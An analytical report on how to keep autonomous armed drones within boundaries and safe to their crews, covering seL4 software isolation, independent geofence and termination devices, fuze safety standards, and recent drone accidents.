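The February 2017 flight is the best evidence. The helicopter flew its route by itself with people on board, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. One attack tried to change the route to take the helicopter into simulated no-fly areas, but failed. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team reported no breach of isolation in the formally verified components. The team called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack", a more cautious claim than DARPA's that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition.

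The requirements did not cover jamming of the radio link or an attacker who had taken over an authorised user's identity. Neither Klein and colleagues nor Cofer and colleagues describe a test in which the red team could install a new system image, including a new kernel and policy. The people who update a drone may have that power, so the tests do not address the risk from maintainers that Anderson raised in 1972.

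The DEF CON trial adds little to this. In a video shown there, the red team hijacked a conventional quadcopter through its camera. On the rebuilt quadcopter, attacks starting from the camera got no further, and the ground operators could restart the camera's virtual machine without disturbing flight control. But DARPA had made the quadcopter unable to fly, and the magazine does not report how many people tried to attack it or for how long.

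The partition had little effect on the helicopter's performance. DARPA reports that the test pilots could not tell the new software from the old, and Cofer and colleagues found no loss of real-time performance. However, the isolated software mainly ran a camera that the aircraft could do without. A strike drone's perception software does much more computing, and the drone cannot complete an autonomous attack without it.

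### False data through a sound partition

A partition controls which messages pass between components, but does not ensure that they are true. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the camera partition can still send incorrect data to the mission manager, which therefore has to check it. Suppose perception software reports a target 300 m east of its true position. The message has the right format and uses a permitted channel, so seL4 delivers it unchanged.

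Checking the format is still worthwhile because attackers often exploit errors in parsers, the routines that read incoming data and turn it into a form the program can use. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) links roughly 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a large public catalogue to parsing. A verified parser would reject a malformed message but would accept the false target position.

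This gap is wider on a strike drone than it was on the HACMS quadcopter, where the engineers could require that the camera software have no influence on the flight. Guidance software has to influence the flight, so designers can only require that it does so within limits. Klein and colleagues say that their method covers only properties that the architecture itself enforces. That includes "the guidance software never writes to the arming controller's memory", because designers can leave out the capability. It doesn't include "the drone never crosses the boundary", because some component has to read each command and compare its effect with the boundary. seL4 can protect that component and make sure that commands pass through it, but it can't ensure that the component's calculation is right. Even a perfect partition would not correct the stopping distance of 54 m that became too short at a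 higher speed.

HACMS also let authorised users give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues considered it a mistake to restrict in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. A safety kernel has to restrict legitimate users, because it must block an order to arm too close to the launch crew even when the order is genuine.

### Checking the messages as well

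*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) adds such a check to the HACMS design. seL4 separates the drone's network software from its flight control software, and a monitor called DATUM is placed between the two. DATUM checks the order and values of MAVLink commands before they reach the flight control software. MAVLink is a widely used drone protocol with more than 300 commands.

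The researchers assume an attacker who controls both the ground station and the drone's network software. They tested three cases in which properly authenticated commands can do harm:

- settings that are each within the permitted range but make the drone unstable in combination
- an order to open the parachute while the drone is climbing
- a list of waypoints of the wrong length, which can make the drone follow part of an old mission

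The HACMS design would have let all three through. DATUM without isolation would not have been enough either, because an attacker in the network software could have sent commands around it. Together, isolation and DATUM meet Anderson's first two requirements for a kernel, that no program can bypass or alter it.

DATUM detected all three cases. But the researchers had written rules for those cases, so the result does not show how many other harmful commands would get through. Some rules also depend on flight data. To block the parachute during a climb, the monitor needs data showing that the drone is climbing. If updated software supplies that data, the rule has a hidden dependency on that software.

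The researchers also measured the cost with two widely used flight control programs, ArduPilot and PX4.

| Set-up | ArduPilot delay | PX4 delay | ArduPilot memory | PX4 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
| With isolation and monitor | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

The monitor added only about 0.25 ms per message. Isolation added more delay, especially with PX4, mostly because of how the researchers had connected the two virtual machines, which they expect to improve. At 20 m/s, a drone flies 12 cm during PX4's total extra delay of about 6 ms, which is small compared with a stopping distance of 54 m. All these figures come from a drone emulated on a powerful PC, and they may differ on a small drone's processor.

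A safety rule can block a useful action as well as add delay. Amorim and colleagues point out that a skilled operator might deliberately open the parachute at a forbidden moment to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. They therefore let engineers adjust the rules to their own experience and needs, which is sensible for a research tool but makes the limits less fixed.

### INSPECTA and software that keeps changing

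HACMS rebuilt its aircraft over more than four years. Its successors try to keep software verified while engineers keep changing it. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* describes PROVERS, a 42-month programme that aims to make formal proof usable by ordinary software engineers and has its own red team. The US company Collins Aerospace leads one of the PROVERS projects, INSPECTA.

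*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) reports that the INSPECTA team ran RapidEdge on seL4. RapidEdge is Collins's mission software for groups of drones, which plans their actions and sends guidance commands to their autopilots. It ran unchanged in a virtual machine and completed a surveillance mission with several drones, in a simulation that included a real onboard computer. This is promising for frequent updates because developers do not have to write the mission software specially for seL4.

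RapidEdge needs several processor cores to perform as intended, but seL4's multicore support was still under development. Two applications did not fit on one core, so the team ran them in the surrounding simulation instead. The isolating kernel therefore limited performance, at least for the time being. Work on a remedy continued in 2026. An seL4 summit abstract reports that the existing way of sharing the kernel between cores can add around 50 per cent overhead to critical operations, and proposes running a separate kernel on each core.

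The isolation was also coarse, because RapidEdge's collision avoidance and the part that sends commands to the autopilot ran in the same virtual machine as the rest of the mission software. An error in any of these parts could still affect the others, as in the first step of the helicopter's conversion. Cofer listed two future additions, a behaviour monitor outside that virtual machine and a separate virtual machine where the team could quickly deploy new functions.

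By 2026, researchers at Kansas State University had extended INSPECTA's tools to generate runtime monitors from the same formal requirements that engineers use for proofs. They were also experimenting with AI agents that write models, code and tests, with people stepping in at set points. Collins Aerospace (2026) proposes that language models write specifications for parsers, because specifications are easier for people to inspect than finished code. If AI speeds up the writing of guidance software, checking will have to speed up too, and such tools may help. The abstracts don't mention any flight of RapidEdge with seL4 or any red-team attack on it.

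The summit work closest to a fixed kernel under changing software comes from ABB, which makes protection and control systems for power and transport networks. ABB evaluated seL4 as a way to run certified safety functions and less critical services on the same hardware. It presented a mechanism for updating the less critical software without disturbing the isolation or timing that the certified functions rely on. ABB did this partly because new EU rules require timely updates over a product's long life, and it wanted to minimize recertification. It also reported limitations and open problems.

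### The MQ-9 retrofit

DARPA is also applying formal methods to an armed drone, the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper. DARPA's June announcement, *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), describes a project of about 24 months, which would end around mid-2027. The project uses tools that analyse existing code and model its behaviour. The announcement mentions neither seL4 nor a partition, so the project should not count as a test of isolation on an armed drone.

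Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* adds that the tools will examine past versions of the Reaper's software, from the user interface to the flight control commands, to show that they find more flaws than conventional testing. Kathleen Fisher, who then headed the DARPA office responsible, told the magazine that a skilled, well-resourced adversary could probably still break in, but it would be much harder.

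The Reaper project is more relevant to the speed of updates. According to DARPA, testing can take 12 to 18 months in a typical software upgrade of an older weapon system. Better analysis could shorten those tests, and a partition could reduce how much needs retesting. A drone that needs new software within weeks would probably need both.

DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, the page for the wider programme, gives aims but no results. It also describes plans for smaller 18-month projects in which a red team would attack a military system before and after engineers apply the tools.

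## Separate devices that enforce a boundary or end a flight

seL4 can isolate a monitor from the guidance software, but both still depend on the same computer. A separate device removes that dependence. It has its own processor, ideally with its own position sensor and power supply, and it watches an autopilot whose software nobody has verified. When the drone is about to cross a boundary, the device can end the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors.

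### NASA's Safeguard

Many commercial drones already have a geofence, a function that keeps them inside a permitted area. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, points out that the geofence usually runs in the autopilot and shares its sensors, processor and operating system, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. The paper gives the example of an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington.

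NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard as an independent geofence with its own processor, satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. Before a flight, the operator loads one area the drone must stay inside and any number it must stay out of. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three boundaries for each area. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The termination boundary lies a distance ε before it, where ε is the furthest the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary comes earlier still, at a distance that depends on ε multiplied by a factor ρ, which the operator sets above 1.

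At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can turn the drone away. At the termination boundary, it signals a separate mechanism that can cut the power or open a parachute. If an update breaks the autopilot's response to warnings, the drone may be lost, but Safeguard should still enforce the boundary.

Safeguard uses two methods to check whether the drone is inside an area, and its developers proved many of the core functions correct. The proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them, so the developers also compared the code with its specification on 500 areas, using 200 test points for each. They checked that any disagreements lay very close to an area's edge.

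In one set of flights, Young and colleagues left Safeguard unconnected while they flew a drone back and forth across a boundary, and found no false alarms or missed detections. They then sent a drone towards a forbidden zone at 8 m/s, and it backed away at each of three warnings. When they simulated an autopilot that ignored the warnings, Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the zone. They used landings in many of these tests to avoid wrecking drones.

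Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, went further and let Safeguard cut the power in two of 48 flights. Two cuts are a small sample, but the first followed a real fault, which made it a better test than planned. When the operator switched to automated flight, the drone surged upwards, then descended without holding its position and drifted downwind towards the boundary. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary. The second cut went to plan. In NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight*, the drone drops from 30 m into a net and is damaged but possibly repairable.

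The extra hardware could add up to about 450 g to a drone. Young and colleagues estimated that a rugged Safeguard would weigh about 8 ounces, and Geuther's team allowed up to another 8 ounces for the unit that cuts the power.

### How far a falling drone travels

Suppose a drone flies level at speed v and height h, and the device needs a time τ to cut the power. Without air drag, the drone keeps its forward speed until it hits the ground, so

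ε = v(τ + √(2h/g))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From 120 m the fall takes 4.9 s. At 20 m/s the drone covers 99 m during the fall, plus 10 m during a half-second delay, so the device must act at least 109 m before the boundary. At 30 m/s it must act 163 m before.

| Height | Speed | Fall time | Buffer | Usable part of a 1 km square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 2.5 s | 59 m | 78% |
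| 30 m | 30 m/s | 2.5 s | 89 m | 68% |
| 120 m | 20 m/s | 4.9 s | 109 m | 61% |
| 120 m | 30 m/s | 4.9 s | 163 m | 45% |

The last column assumes that the buffer applies along every edge regardless of the drone's heading, as Geuther and colleagues describe for Safeguard's calculation. Even a drone flying parallel to the boundary therefore can't use the buffer strip. Braking from 20 m/s took only 54 m in the earlier example, so a device that can only cut the power needs about twice that margin when the drone is at a height of 120 m.

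Safeguard recalculates the buffer from the speed and height it measures, so it avoids the problem of the fixed 54 m buffer. A faster drone needs a larger buffer, which leaves it less area to fly in.

The formula is only an estimate, and both of NASA's drones travelled further than it predicts. One fell from 39 m in an 8-knot wind and landed about 18 m away, 6 m further than the drag-free prediction. The other fell from 28.5 m in a 6-knot wind and landed about 15 m away, 3 m further than predicted. Drag slows the fall, which gives the wind more time to push the drone. The second drone's falling speed levelled off at about 17 m/s, and with that limit a fall from 120 m takes about 8 s rather than 4.9 s. Drag also slows a fast drone's forward motion, so the 109 m figure could be too long in still air and too short with a strong tailwind.

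Geuther's team allowed for this by adding a fixed 10 m, which was enough for a 15-knot wind as long as the drone flew below 30 m and slower than 5 m/s. This is a hidden dependency, like the 54 m. If an update let the drone fly at 120 m, the stored 10 m would no longer cover the wind.

### Shared satellite positioning

Safeguard has its own satellite receiver, but it uses the same satellites as the autopilot's receiver, so one jammer can block both even though the processors are separate. Young and colleagues recognised this shared weakness and tested Safeguard with a second positioning system that uses small radio transmitters on the ground. This works on a test range or in a city that installs the transmitters, but an attacking drone can't count on having them over enemy territory.

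In the 2020 flights, Safeguard compared two GPS sources and ended the flight if either failed or if they disagreed too much. This comparison catches a broken receiver but may miss a false signal that shifts both positions equally, because the two sources would still agree.

If the device ends the flight whenever it loses its position, an enemy can bring down drones with a jammer alone, but if it lets the flight continue, nothing enforces the boundary. Inertial sensors can keep estimating the position during jamming, but their error grows with time, and the device has to add that error to its buffer. If the possible error reaches 100 m, the 109 m buffer becomes 209 m, and the usable part of the square shrinks from 61 to 34 per cent.

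Russian jamming has sent Ukrainian drones off course and across NATO's border, according to Arab News' *Ukrainian drone pilots turn a military exercise in Sweden*. Satellite positioning was least reliable on the flights where a boundary device would have been most useful.

### Monitoring more than the boundary

In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues put Safeguard into a larger system that also monitored other hazards. It ran on separate computers aboard an eight-rotor drone with a commercial autopilot.

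| Hazard | Trigger | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Drone would fall across a boundary | Safeguard's prediction | Land at once |
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure levels set at 6 satellites and 10 m of uncertainty | Land at once |
| Low battery | Less than 200 s of flight left | Land at once |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Signal below a minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Obstacle | Closer than 50 feet | Hover |
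| Danger to people below | Likelihood of losing control, combined with the expected harm | Assigned landing or land at once |

On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only logged the commands it would have given. On 54 more flights, up to October 2023, it could send them to the autopilot. In one of these flights it commanded two hovers, one assigned landing and one immediate landing. When two hazards occurred together, it issued the more urgent command, as designed. Ancel and colleagues found no significant delays, and the autopilot carried out the commands almost immediately in nearly all cases.

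The buildings and crowds were virtual, so the flights tested the system's logic more than its ability to detect real dangers. The system also produced results about once a second, and a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 20 m in that time.

A more serious limitation is that the separate computers sent every command through the autopilot, as a request for one of its ordinary flight modes. They could detect that the autopilot had failed, but they could not fly the drone or cut its power. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller for that case. This system therefore has less physical control over the drone than Safeguard with its own power cut.

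The pilot also had a switch to disconnect the system, and used it after interventions so the aircraft could fly past the virtual hazard. This was sensible in a test, but on a combat drone the same switch would let a crew remove a limit whenever they wanted to exceed it.

### Monitors in programmable hardware

In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Systems without Verifying Software*, Stamenkovich (2019) at Virginia Tech moved the monitors from software to a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Each safety rule has its own circuit, so a busy guidance program can't slow the check down. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as "the height never exceeds 30 m". A partly automatic process turns these rules into circuits.

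Stamenkovich added the monitors to an off-the-shelf drone without modifying it physically. Violating any monitored rule triggered an override that kept enforcing the corrective action. The result is encouraging for drones that a military buys rather than designs. The monitors process data independently of the software they check, but they may use the same sensor data, and Stamenkovich notes that they depend on that data being reliable.

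A follow-up thesis, *Trusted Unmanned Aerial System Operations* (2020), used such monitors to keep an off-the-shelf drone inside a three-dimensional cage. It also tested monitors for flight plan, stability and collision avoidance on a simulated long-distance flight. Operators can configure the monitors over a wireless link instead of reprogramming the chip for every flight, but this also creates the kind of maintenance route that worried Anderson in 1972.

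### False terminations

A device that ends flights will sometimes end one that was in no danger of breaking a limit. Poor reception is one possible cause. Geuther and colleagues at first mounted Safeguard's antennas on a lower tray, and position errors fell sharply when they moved the antennas to the top of the drone. Their 48 flights are too few to show that false terminations are rare. Even if none had ended in one, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

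This problem is worse when faults are rare. Suppose one flight in 1,000 is about to leave its area, and the device wrongly ends one flight in 100. Over 1,000 flights, it would end about 11, 10 of them by mistake. Crews would mostly see the device destroy good drones, and they would have a reasonable case for making it less strict.

Widening the permitted area, shrinking the buffer, and making the device wait for confirmation all have drawbacks. For example, at 30 m/s, each extra second of waiting lets the drone travel another 30 m, so it may land outside the boundary unless the buffer grows by the same amount.

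Geuther's team set a limit of 5 m/s and 30 m for the competition it was preparing, after tests at those values produced few warnings and no terminations on the planned path. A 5 m/s limit is acceptable in a search competition but not for a strike drone under fire, so the strike drone's designers would be under pressure to change the buffer instead. If the drone carries a warhead, a false termination can also endanger people, and the level of danger depends on the arming rules.

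### Limits on two armed systems

The Danish company Nordic Wing makes the Raptor 2, an attack drone that Sweden has ordered for delivery in the second quarter of 2027. Its co-founder Jonas Münster told Nordic Defence Sector, a trade publication, that the drone destroys itself in the air if it cannot acquire its target, runs low on power, suffers a critical failure, or loses its radio uplink for a prolonged period. Army Technology also lists a remote self-destruct and "three-stage safety mechanisms" for the Swedish purchase.

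It is not public whether any of this runs on hardware separate from the guidance software. A separate device would suit some of the four conditions better than others. A small circuit can measure battery voltage or time since the last radio message, but only the perception software can determine whether the drone has acquired its target. Münster says the company constantly upgrades its software and hardware. An update that changes what counts as "acquired" would also change when the drone destroys itself.

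None of the four conditions is a geographical boundary. Self-destruction is also dangerous, because at the wrong moment it sets off a warhead above anyone below. The radio condition is vulnerable to jamming, as satellite positioning is. A jammer could destroy the drone if the time limit is short, but a long limit could let the drone fly for many kilometres without supervision.

In January 2026, a small drone at a Swedish test site detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the parameters and started the mission, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). A standby pilot stayed connected but never intervened. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied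 on a map drawn by people.

It is also not public whether a separate device kept the drone within the area drawn on that map. Scaleout, the software company behind the test, describes its design in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). Five modules, from target detection to steering, run on one onboard computer that works with the flight controller. The description includes a way to send updated detection models to whole groups of drones without manual work, but no boundary monitor. If that computer also reads the map, the human-drawn area is only an instruction to the mission software and does not limit what the software can do.

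The accounts describe one independent safeguard, a standby pilot, who needs a radio link. Scaleout promotes the system for places without a radio link.

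## What munition safety standards demand of an arming controller

Shells, bombs and missiles had a separate safety device long before drones had geofences. A weapon's fuze has to set off the warhead at the target and no earlier. The arming controller is the part of the fuze that prevents early detonation. It does not steer the weapon, and it has to protect the launch crew even when the guidance is completely wrong.

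The rules for arming controllers grew out of accidents. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a set of slides by a US Army engineer, says that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads often went off unintentionally. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical signs of launch or flight before a weapon could arm. The US military's standard for fuze safety, MIL-STD-1316, goes back to the 1960s.

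The current revision of the US standard, MIL-STD-1316F, dates from August 2017. NATO issued the current version of its matching standard, STANAG 4187, in June 2022. The two are so similar because the working group that writes the US standards also co-chairs the NATO team (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026, *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*).

### What MIL-STD-1316F requires

Janow (2012) presented the main demands in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* while the revision was still a draft. Janow chaired the US Army's fuze safety board at the time.

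A safety feature is a lock that must open before the warhead can arm. At least two must be independent, and designers must minimise the chance that one cause defeats both. Otherwise a single mishap, such as a depot fire, could arm the warhead.

A fuze may arm only through a sequence of actions that follows from conditions it senses during and after launch. These conditions are "environments" in the standard's terms, as distinct from events such as a launch command. Launch acceleration is an environment because the weapon physically undergoes it, whereas a software error could produce a launch command while the weapon is still in its crate. At least one lock must therefore stay shut until launch is physically under way.

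The fuze must also not arm until the weapon has travelled the safe separation distance, beyond which its explosion poses an acceptably small danger to the people who launched it. Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, compares this distance to the gap between two cars. If the safe gap is five car lengths, a fuze that arms at 5.1 lengths is acceptable and one that arms at three is not.

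The requirement that matters most for frequent updates is that designers isolate the control of the safety features from every other process in the weapon. The logic that controls arming must do nothing else. If isolation is technically impossible, anything that is not isolated, including software, counts as part of the fuze and must meet the whole standard. Anderson's panel had demanded the same of programs exempt from a security kernel's check. The fuze's designers must also explain the exception to the review board and prove that the weapon is still safe.

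In one of Lalbahadur's quiz questions, a proposed design breaks this rule by having the weapon's guidance processor sense the launch acceleration and report it to the fuze. Lalbahadur asks why this is not a valid arming environment, and one of the suggested answers is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. Under the isolation rule, the guidance processor and its software would also become part of the fuze, so every guidance update could need a fuze safety review. A separate sensor adds expense and weight, but it keeps the updates out of the fuze.

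### Logic that nobody may reprogram

Many arming controllers now use chips instead of clockwork. The Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012), known as JOTP-051, sets the rules for those chips. It covers devices from simple fixed logic to microcontrollers and the field-programmable gate arrays that Stamenkovich used for flight monitors. Its requirements are unchanged from a 2011 version, and *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011) gives the reasons for many of them.

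Under the manual, a logic device in a safety feature "shall not be re-programmable". Conditions the weapon may realistically meet in service must not be able to alter it, and its logic must not be stored in memory that loses its contents without power. Manufacturers may not optimise or otherwise change an approved design, so an improved version is a new design that needs a new review. Every unit they produce must have an identical configuration.

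Some settings can still vary, such as the arming delay, which may need to be longer for some missions than for others. The manual allows the weapon to receive the delay as data, with robust checks on the transmission, but recommends fixing a minimum delay in hardware, set as high as practical. A wrong message could then make the delay too short for the mission, but not shorter than that minimum.

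The manual also requires each safety feature to use the simplest device that can practically do the job, because a complex chip may have modes of operation that nobody has recognised. Designers must disclose every function in the device, including unused ones, and disable anything that has no role in operation.

MIL-STD-1316F requires at least two separate logic devices in fuzes that keep the warhead safe electronically, without a physical barrier inside the explosive train. JOTP-051 adds that if all the safety features use logic, at least two must use dissimilar types of device, because two identical chips could have the same design flaw. The logic for each feature must be physically and functionally separate from the logic for the others. Where practical, at least one feature should use no complex chip.

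The locks and the rest of the weapon may also share a power supply. Hughes says a disturbance in the supply must not weaken a safety feature. The manual also recommends keeping the safety logic's power separate from that of the platform and its radio, and applying it as late as possible, since an electronic arming controller is safe without power. Because this is a recommendation, a drone could run everything from one battery and still comply, as long as its designers can show that a voltage drop does no harm.

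### Review boards and fault trees

A review board, not the designer, decides whether a fuze meets these demands. The Army Fuze Safety Review Board has judged the Army's fuzes since 1970. *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026) describes an independent board with a chairman, an executive secretary, seven voting members from different Army commands and 13 expert advisers. The Navy and Air Force have their own counterparts. According to Redington, each board insists on knowing exactly how a fuze works, so companies cannot keep that secret from the reviewers.

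The board reviews new designs and any modification that affects fuze safety. A guidance update that does not affect fuze safety needs no further board review. This saves a great deal of time, but someone has to judge correctly that the update has no such effect.

The main evidence that designers bring is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause an accident. Suppose that A and B are the probabilities of two independent faults. If the accident needs both faults, its probability is

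P = A × B

If either fault is enough, the probability is

P = A + B − A × B

The tree's main purpose is to show that no single fault can cause the accident. Redington also gives the highest failure rates the standard accepts for launched munitions.

| Period | Arms too early | Explodes too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before it leaves the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
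| Before the safe separation distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Redington reports that in these calculations, under the Army board's guidance, analysts assign software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of around 100 per cent. They can then leave that branch of the fault tree unexamined, provided that the accident also requires an unlikely fault elsewhere. For example, if the program that triggers the warhead always fires at the wrong moment, but the locks are wrongly open only once in a million uses, the accident happens only once in a million uses.

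This is very useful for a drone with frequent updates, because no update can worsen the result of an analysis that already assumes the software always fails. Ammann's traffic-light proof has the same advantage. But the multiplication is valid only if the software has no influence on the locks.

### Two locks and a common cause

Suppose each of two locks wrongly opens once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both wrongly open together once in a million uses, which just meets the limit for arming before launch.

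Now suppose that 1 per cent of each lock's failures come from a cause that opens both. Let p be the failure rate of one lock and β the share of failures with a common cause. The probability that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00001 + 0.00000098

or 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the common cause, although it accounts for only one in 100 of each lock's failures. The next table gives other values, and shows what happens if the designers add a third lock that the same cause can also open.

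| Failures with a common cause | Two locks fail, per million uses | Three locks fail, per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a common cause can make all the locks fail, adding the third makes almost no difference. Finding what the locks share and removing it would do more good. These figures are only illustrative, and the real share of failures with a common cause is hard to estimate because the failures are rare and their causes often unexpected. Redington warns that the result of any fault tree depends on the assumed probabilities, and thinks an analysis that relies on figures below one in a trillion has missed the point.

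The revised standard added a definition of common-cause failure. Janow distinguishes it from common-mode failure, in which several parts fail in the same way, perhaps for different reasons. Dissimilar chips help against a design flaw that identical chips would share, but not if both get their data from the same flight controller, because one wrong speed value can then open both locks. For that fault, the drone is in the bottom row of the table.

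Extra locks also make the warhead less reliable. If each lock independently stays shut by mistake in 1 per cent of attacks, the warhead fails to arm in 1.99 per cent of attacks with two locks and 2.97 per cent with three. A commander sees these duds much more often than the accidents that the locks prevent.

### Why drones strain these rules

An artillery shell accelerates at thousands of g when fired, and nothing in a depot or truck accelerates it that hard for as long. A small drone may lift off at less than 1 g. If a soldier drops the same drone from 1 m and it stops within 1 cm, the average deceleration is about 100 g. Handling can therefore produce larger forces than launch, so the arming controller needs some other sign that the drone is in flight.

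Speed, height and distance from the launch point are more distinctive, but on a small drone the flight controller usually measures them already. Using its measurements instead of adding another sensor would create the hidden dependency that the isolation rule is meant to prevent.

A timer needs no flight data, but it ensures a safe distance only if the drone flies away as expected. A drone with an airspeed of 20 m/s covers 200 m in 10 seconds in still air, but only 100 m into a 10 m/s headwind. If an update makes the drone hover above the launch point for 10 seconds to improve its position estimate, the timer will run out while the drone is directly over the crew, even though nobody has changed the arming controller.

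Long flights cause another problem, because the standard's arming delay protects the crew only on the way out. A shell does not come back, but a drone flying at 20 m/s passes the 200 m mark 10 seconds into a 30-minute flight and could later fly back over its own side with an armed warhead.

Some drones also return without having attacked. Their arming controllers must be able to make an armed warhead safe again, and people must be able to tell that this has happened. Land mines are a closer precedent than shells, because friendly troops may pass them, recover them and lay them again. Janow's preview included an appendix on those situations and definitions for weapons that have partly or fully returned to a safe state. Failing to make a warhead safe is a fault of omission, and a jammer can cause it if the step depends on a radio command.

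A drone that crashes may never receive such a command. The revised standard requires electrically initiated fuzes to get rid of their firing energy once their working life ends or the fuze fails. Revision E limited this to 30 minutes, but according to Janow, the new rule requires only that the time be as short as operations allow. This flexibility makes sense for a drone that may spend half an hour in the air, but it also means that soldiers cannot rely on one waiting time for every crashed drone.

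A fatal accident in September 2026 shows why this matters. According to Xinhua's *2 Israeli soldiers killed in drone incident in northern Gaza Strip* (2026), an Israeli military drone crashed inside an Israeli outpost and exploded after two soldiers approached and apparently touched it. Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026) adds that the soldiers had switched off its remote control and were moving it away from other troops. The military grounded all its attack and munition-dropping drones pending an investigation.

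The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* cites a report by the Israeli news outlet N12 that drones of this type had failed to detonate at least seven times before. In three other incidents in 2025, they had exploded while soldiers were examining them. The reports do not establish the cause, so they do not show that an arming controller failed. But switching off the remote control did not make the warhead safe, so duds are a safety hazard as well as a loss of performance.

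In a less serious accident, a US Army explosive charge went off while soldiers were disconnecting it from a small drone, and one of them suffered cuts and concussion. An Army explosives safety specialist suspected static electricity or a stray current, and wrote in a memo that the rush to field drones meant "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". The Daily Beast reported that CBS News had obtained the memo. AlterNet's *Army specialist warns Pentagon basic safeguards 'are being ignored'* adds that the charge exploded indoors and that nobody asked the Army's investigation centre to look into it. The centre said that an accident must cause a certain value of damage, a permanent injury or a death to qualify for an investigation. With that threshold, the Army could easily miss minor accidents that would reveal a common cause before it kills someone.

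### What the arming controller leaves to others

The arming controller's function ends once the weapon has armed at a safe distance. It does not check whether the target is correct, whether civilians are nearby, or whether the attack should still go ahead. It would also have armed the weapon if the drone in the Swedish test had selected an ambulance instead of an armoured vehicle.

The review process has the same gap. Redington describes the fuze boards as concerned with safety from production until the weapon is a safe distance away. A separate Army board considers the danger to people under the flight path, the weapon's reliability and unexploded munitions. None of these boards is responsible for judging the choice of target.

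The boundary is less visible in modern hardware, because the fuze may also detect targets. Lalbahadur, who became chairman of the Army board in 2016, told Barth that today's fuzes include artificial intelligence features for target detection. These need updating when the enemy's vehicles change, while the arming logic next to them must stay fixed, so the partition has to run through the fuze itself. Lalbahadur's *US and NATO Fuzing Related Standards* says in its summary of the coming revision that control of the safety logic "must be dedicated and isolated", which rules out putting target detection and arming in one program.

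### Faster approval and common devices for small drones

In July 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to field small drones much faster. His memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025), gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to a request to arm a small drone. It also calls for software and firmware updates within hours, subject to an automated cybersecurity check and quick approval by a commander, and for models to be retrained nightly on the day's data.

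The two deadlines suit a partition between guidance and arming software, since guidance can change overnight while arming changes still go to a board. But the memo does not specify which firmware it covers, and letting units update an arming controller's firmware within hours would conflict with JOTP-051. The 30-day deadline is for a response, which may be a refusal. The memo exempts most small drones from the usual airworthiness requirements but does not mention MIL-STD-1316.

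In August 2026, Ostar-Exel and Picinic still listed MIL-STD-1316 as mandatory, though revision G and a revision of JOTP-051 were under way. They named artificial intelligence, new logic devices and unmanned weapons among the reasons for updating the standards, but did not say whether the updates would change the ban on reprogramming, which does more than any other clause to keep the arming controller fixed.

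They also presented JOTP-057, a new document that addresses the problem of the unused drone directly, with guidelines for armed-drone fuzes that operators control remotely and can recover safely. A NATO counterpart, STANAG 4809, was due for ratification in September 2026. The slides list the drone guidance as optional, depending on whether it applies, so it supplements the older standard.

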